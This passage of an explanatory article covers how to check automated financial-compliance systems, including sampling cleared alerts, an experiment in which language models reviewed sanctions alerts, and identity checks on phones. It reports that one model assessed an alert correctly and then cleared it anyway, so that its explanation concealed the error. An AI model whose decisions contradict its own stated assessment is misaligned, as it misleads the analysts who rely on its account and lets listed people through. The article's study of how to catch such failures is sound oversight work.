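Someone also has to act on the alarm. Throughout 2020, a TD Bank executive received reports that repeatedly highlighted unusual transactions by one of the laundering networks. The executive did not read them carefully, wrongly assuming that colleagues received them too. An alarm should go to a named person, and to someone else if that person doesn't respond.

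### How many cleared cases to review

The last check is to give reviewers a random sample of the cases that the system cleared. If a share p of cleared cases are misses, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance,

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

If the system misses 1 in 1,000, n is 2,995. Dividing 3 by the miss rate gives a close approximation, here 3,000. Both figures assume that the reviewer recognises every miss. A reviewer who recognised only 55% of them would need about 5,450 cases.

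Starling could have managed with far fewer by running a random sample of customers through a second, independent screening tool. The corrected system raised one alert for every 73 customers. If each alert concerned a different customer, a sample of about 220 would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one alert that the original system had missed. Most such alerts would have been false, but even a false one would have shown that the original system was not checking the same names.

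Random review can also find faults that nobody thought to test for. Payment terminals that send random payments online have the same advantage.

### AI that closes alerts

Several companies now use AI to research or close compliance alerts, but their published results mostly concern speed. *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026) reports an Omaha bank's claim that AI agents have halved research time for alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering. This figure doesn't show how many real cases the agents miss.

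Overall accuracy can also be misleading. Tarre (2026), in *Shield adds AI agents to AmplifAI compliance suite*, describes Shield's AI agent, which assesses alerts about employees' messages. Shield cites industry data showing that an average financial institution gets about a million such alerts a year, of which fewer than 0.02% go beyond the first review. As with rare frauds, a program that dismissed every alert would look almost perfectly accurate.

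Huyut's experiment, published in November 2026, measured misses. Three open language models reviewed sanctions alerts under a written policy that let them clear an alert only if the date of birth clearly conflicted with the list or the name was really a different one. Huyut compared them with a fixed rule that cleared alerts only when the dates of birth conflicted.

| Method | Listed people wrongly cleared, out of 1,097 | Innocent customers passed to an investigator, per 1,000 screened |
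|---|---|---|
| Fixed date rule | 0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 0.6 |

The models saved investigators a lot of work, but each wrongly cleared about 2% of the listed people. DeepSeek's model mostly treated small date differences, such as a swapped day and month, as conflicts, which was against the policy. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a public benchmark for matching sanctions records, found the same weakness in language models. Gemma often treated names with typos or reordered words as different names.

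Qwen's model usually assessed the name and date correctly and then cleared the alert anyway. An analyst who read only its explanation would have seen nothing wrong. Software could catch this error with a simple check of whether the decision follows from the model's assessment.

The name-matching software missed more listed people than any of the models did. It raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed people in the test, and most of those 83 had names with Turkish spellings. The exact number depends on the mix of names Huyut chose, but a bank with many customers who have such names should probably improve its matching before it automates the reviews.

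The experiment also had a fault that raised no alert. Huyut had planned to test whether the models were nearly as safe as the fixed rule, and the models passed. But the rule had missed some listed people, which should have been impossible. Huyut traced the misses to 21 customers whose dates of birth the data-generating program had set wrongly. With those customers excluded, the rule missed nobody and all three models failed the test. The table also excludes them.

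Huyut suggests having a rule compare the dates and a model judge only the names, but did not test this combination. The models tested were fairly small and ran without extended reasoning, so stronger ones may do better.

For money-laundering alerts, AI has also done more to reduce false alarms than to find additional cases. In the simulated data of Torres and colleagues, fixed rules found 78% of the suspicious alerts, slightly more than the best language-model system did. However, only 18% of the alerts that the rules escalated were suspicious, compared with about three times that share for the language-model system.

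From July 2027, EU rules against money laundering will require "meaningful human intervention" in automated decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer. Huyut argues that people should check a sample of the alerts a model has cleared, because the model can clear someone on a sanctions list by mistake.

Random sampling alone would be a slow way to find wrongly cleared alerts. Suppose one alert in 1,000 concerns a listed person and the model wrongly clears 2% of those people. That is one mistake in every 50,000 alerts, so a bank would have to review about 150,000 cleared alerts for a 95% chance of finding one. If the bank instead planted alerts about known listed people, it would need only 149 for the same chance.

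### Out-of-date lists and models on phones

A phone could easily store a list of a few thousand names and use it to check a payee when there is no connection. The bank would still have to screen its customers on a server, because a customer who passes one check may be added to the list later, while their phone is switched off. Starling now screens its customers daily instead of every 14 days.

TD Bank's monitoring rules relied on a list of high-risk countries that it had not updated since 2013, although it kept a newer list elsewhere. On phones, an outdated list may affect only some customers and be harder to notice. If 30,000 of a million phones stopped updating their lists, the total number of alerts would fall by only about 3%, which could be mistaken for normal variation.

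With each result, the phone should therefore send its list version, its model version and the number of records it loaded. The server can then compare alert rates between versions and reject results from old ones. The list should also have an expiry date, after which the app treats the check as failed and escalates the case or takes its default action.

If a phone sends only alerts, the server can't tell whether the model found nothing or never ran. The phone therefore needs to report every completed check, even if it keeps the customer's data private. After each update, the app could also run a few stored test cases with known answers and return to the previous version if any result is wrong.

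### Which identity checks can run locally

When a customer opens an account by phone, the app typically photographs an identity document and then checks that a live person is in front of the camera. A phone can do part of each job:

| Check | On the phone | On the server |
|---|---|---|
| Document capture | Find the document, reject a blurred photo, read the text | Look for signs of forgery seen in other applications, check records of stolen documents |
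| Liveness | Look for signs of a real face instead of a photo or screen | Check for evidence that the video came from the phone's camera |
| Face comparison | Compare the customer's face with the document's photo | Repeat the comparison in doubtful cases |
| Sanctions | Make a provisional check of the name | Screen against the current list, then again every day |

Document capture is the safest of these to leave to the phone, because the customer can retake a bad photo immediately. Slow phones may still need another route, as the failed card scans in the Boxer study showed. Liveness checks are riskier to leave there, because a fraudster who controls the phone could feed the app a recorded video or fake the result. The server should escalate the case if the phone can't prove that its software is genuine.

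A liveness model that accepted everyone would also fail without raising an alert, because honest customers would have no reason to complain and fraudsters wouldn't report it. The bank could have testers regularly try to pass with printed photos, replayed videos and masks. If the app rejected all of 149 independent attempts with printed photos, the bank could be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of similar attempts would succeed. Videos and masks would need separate tests.
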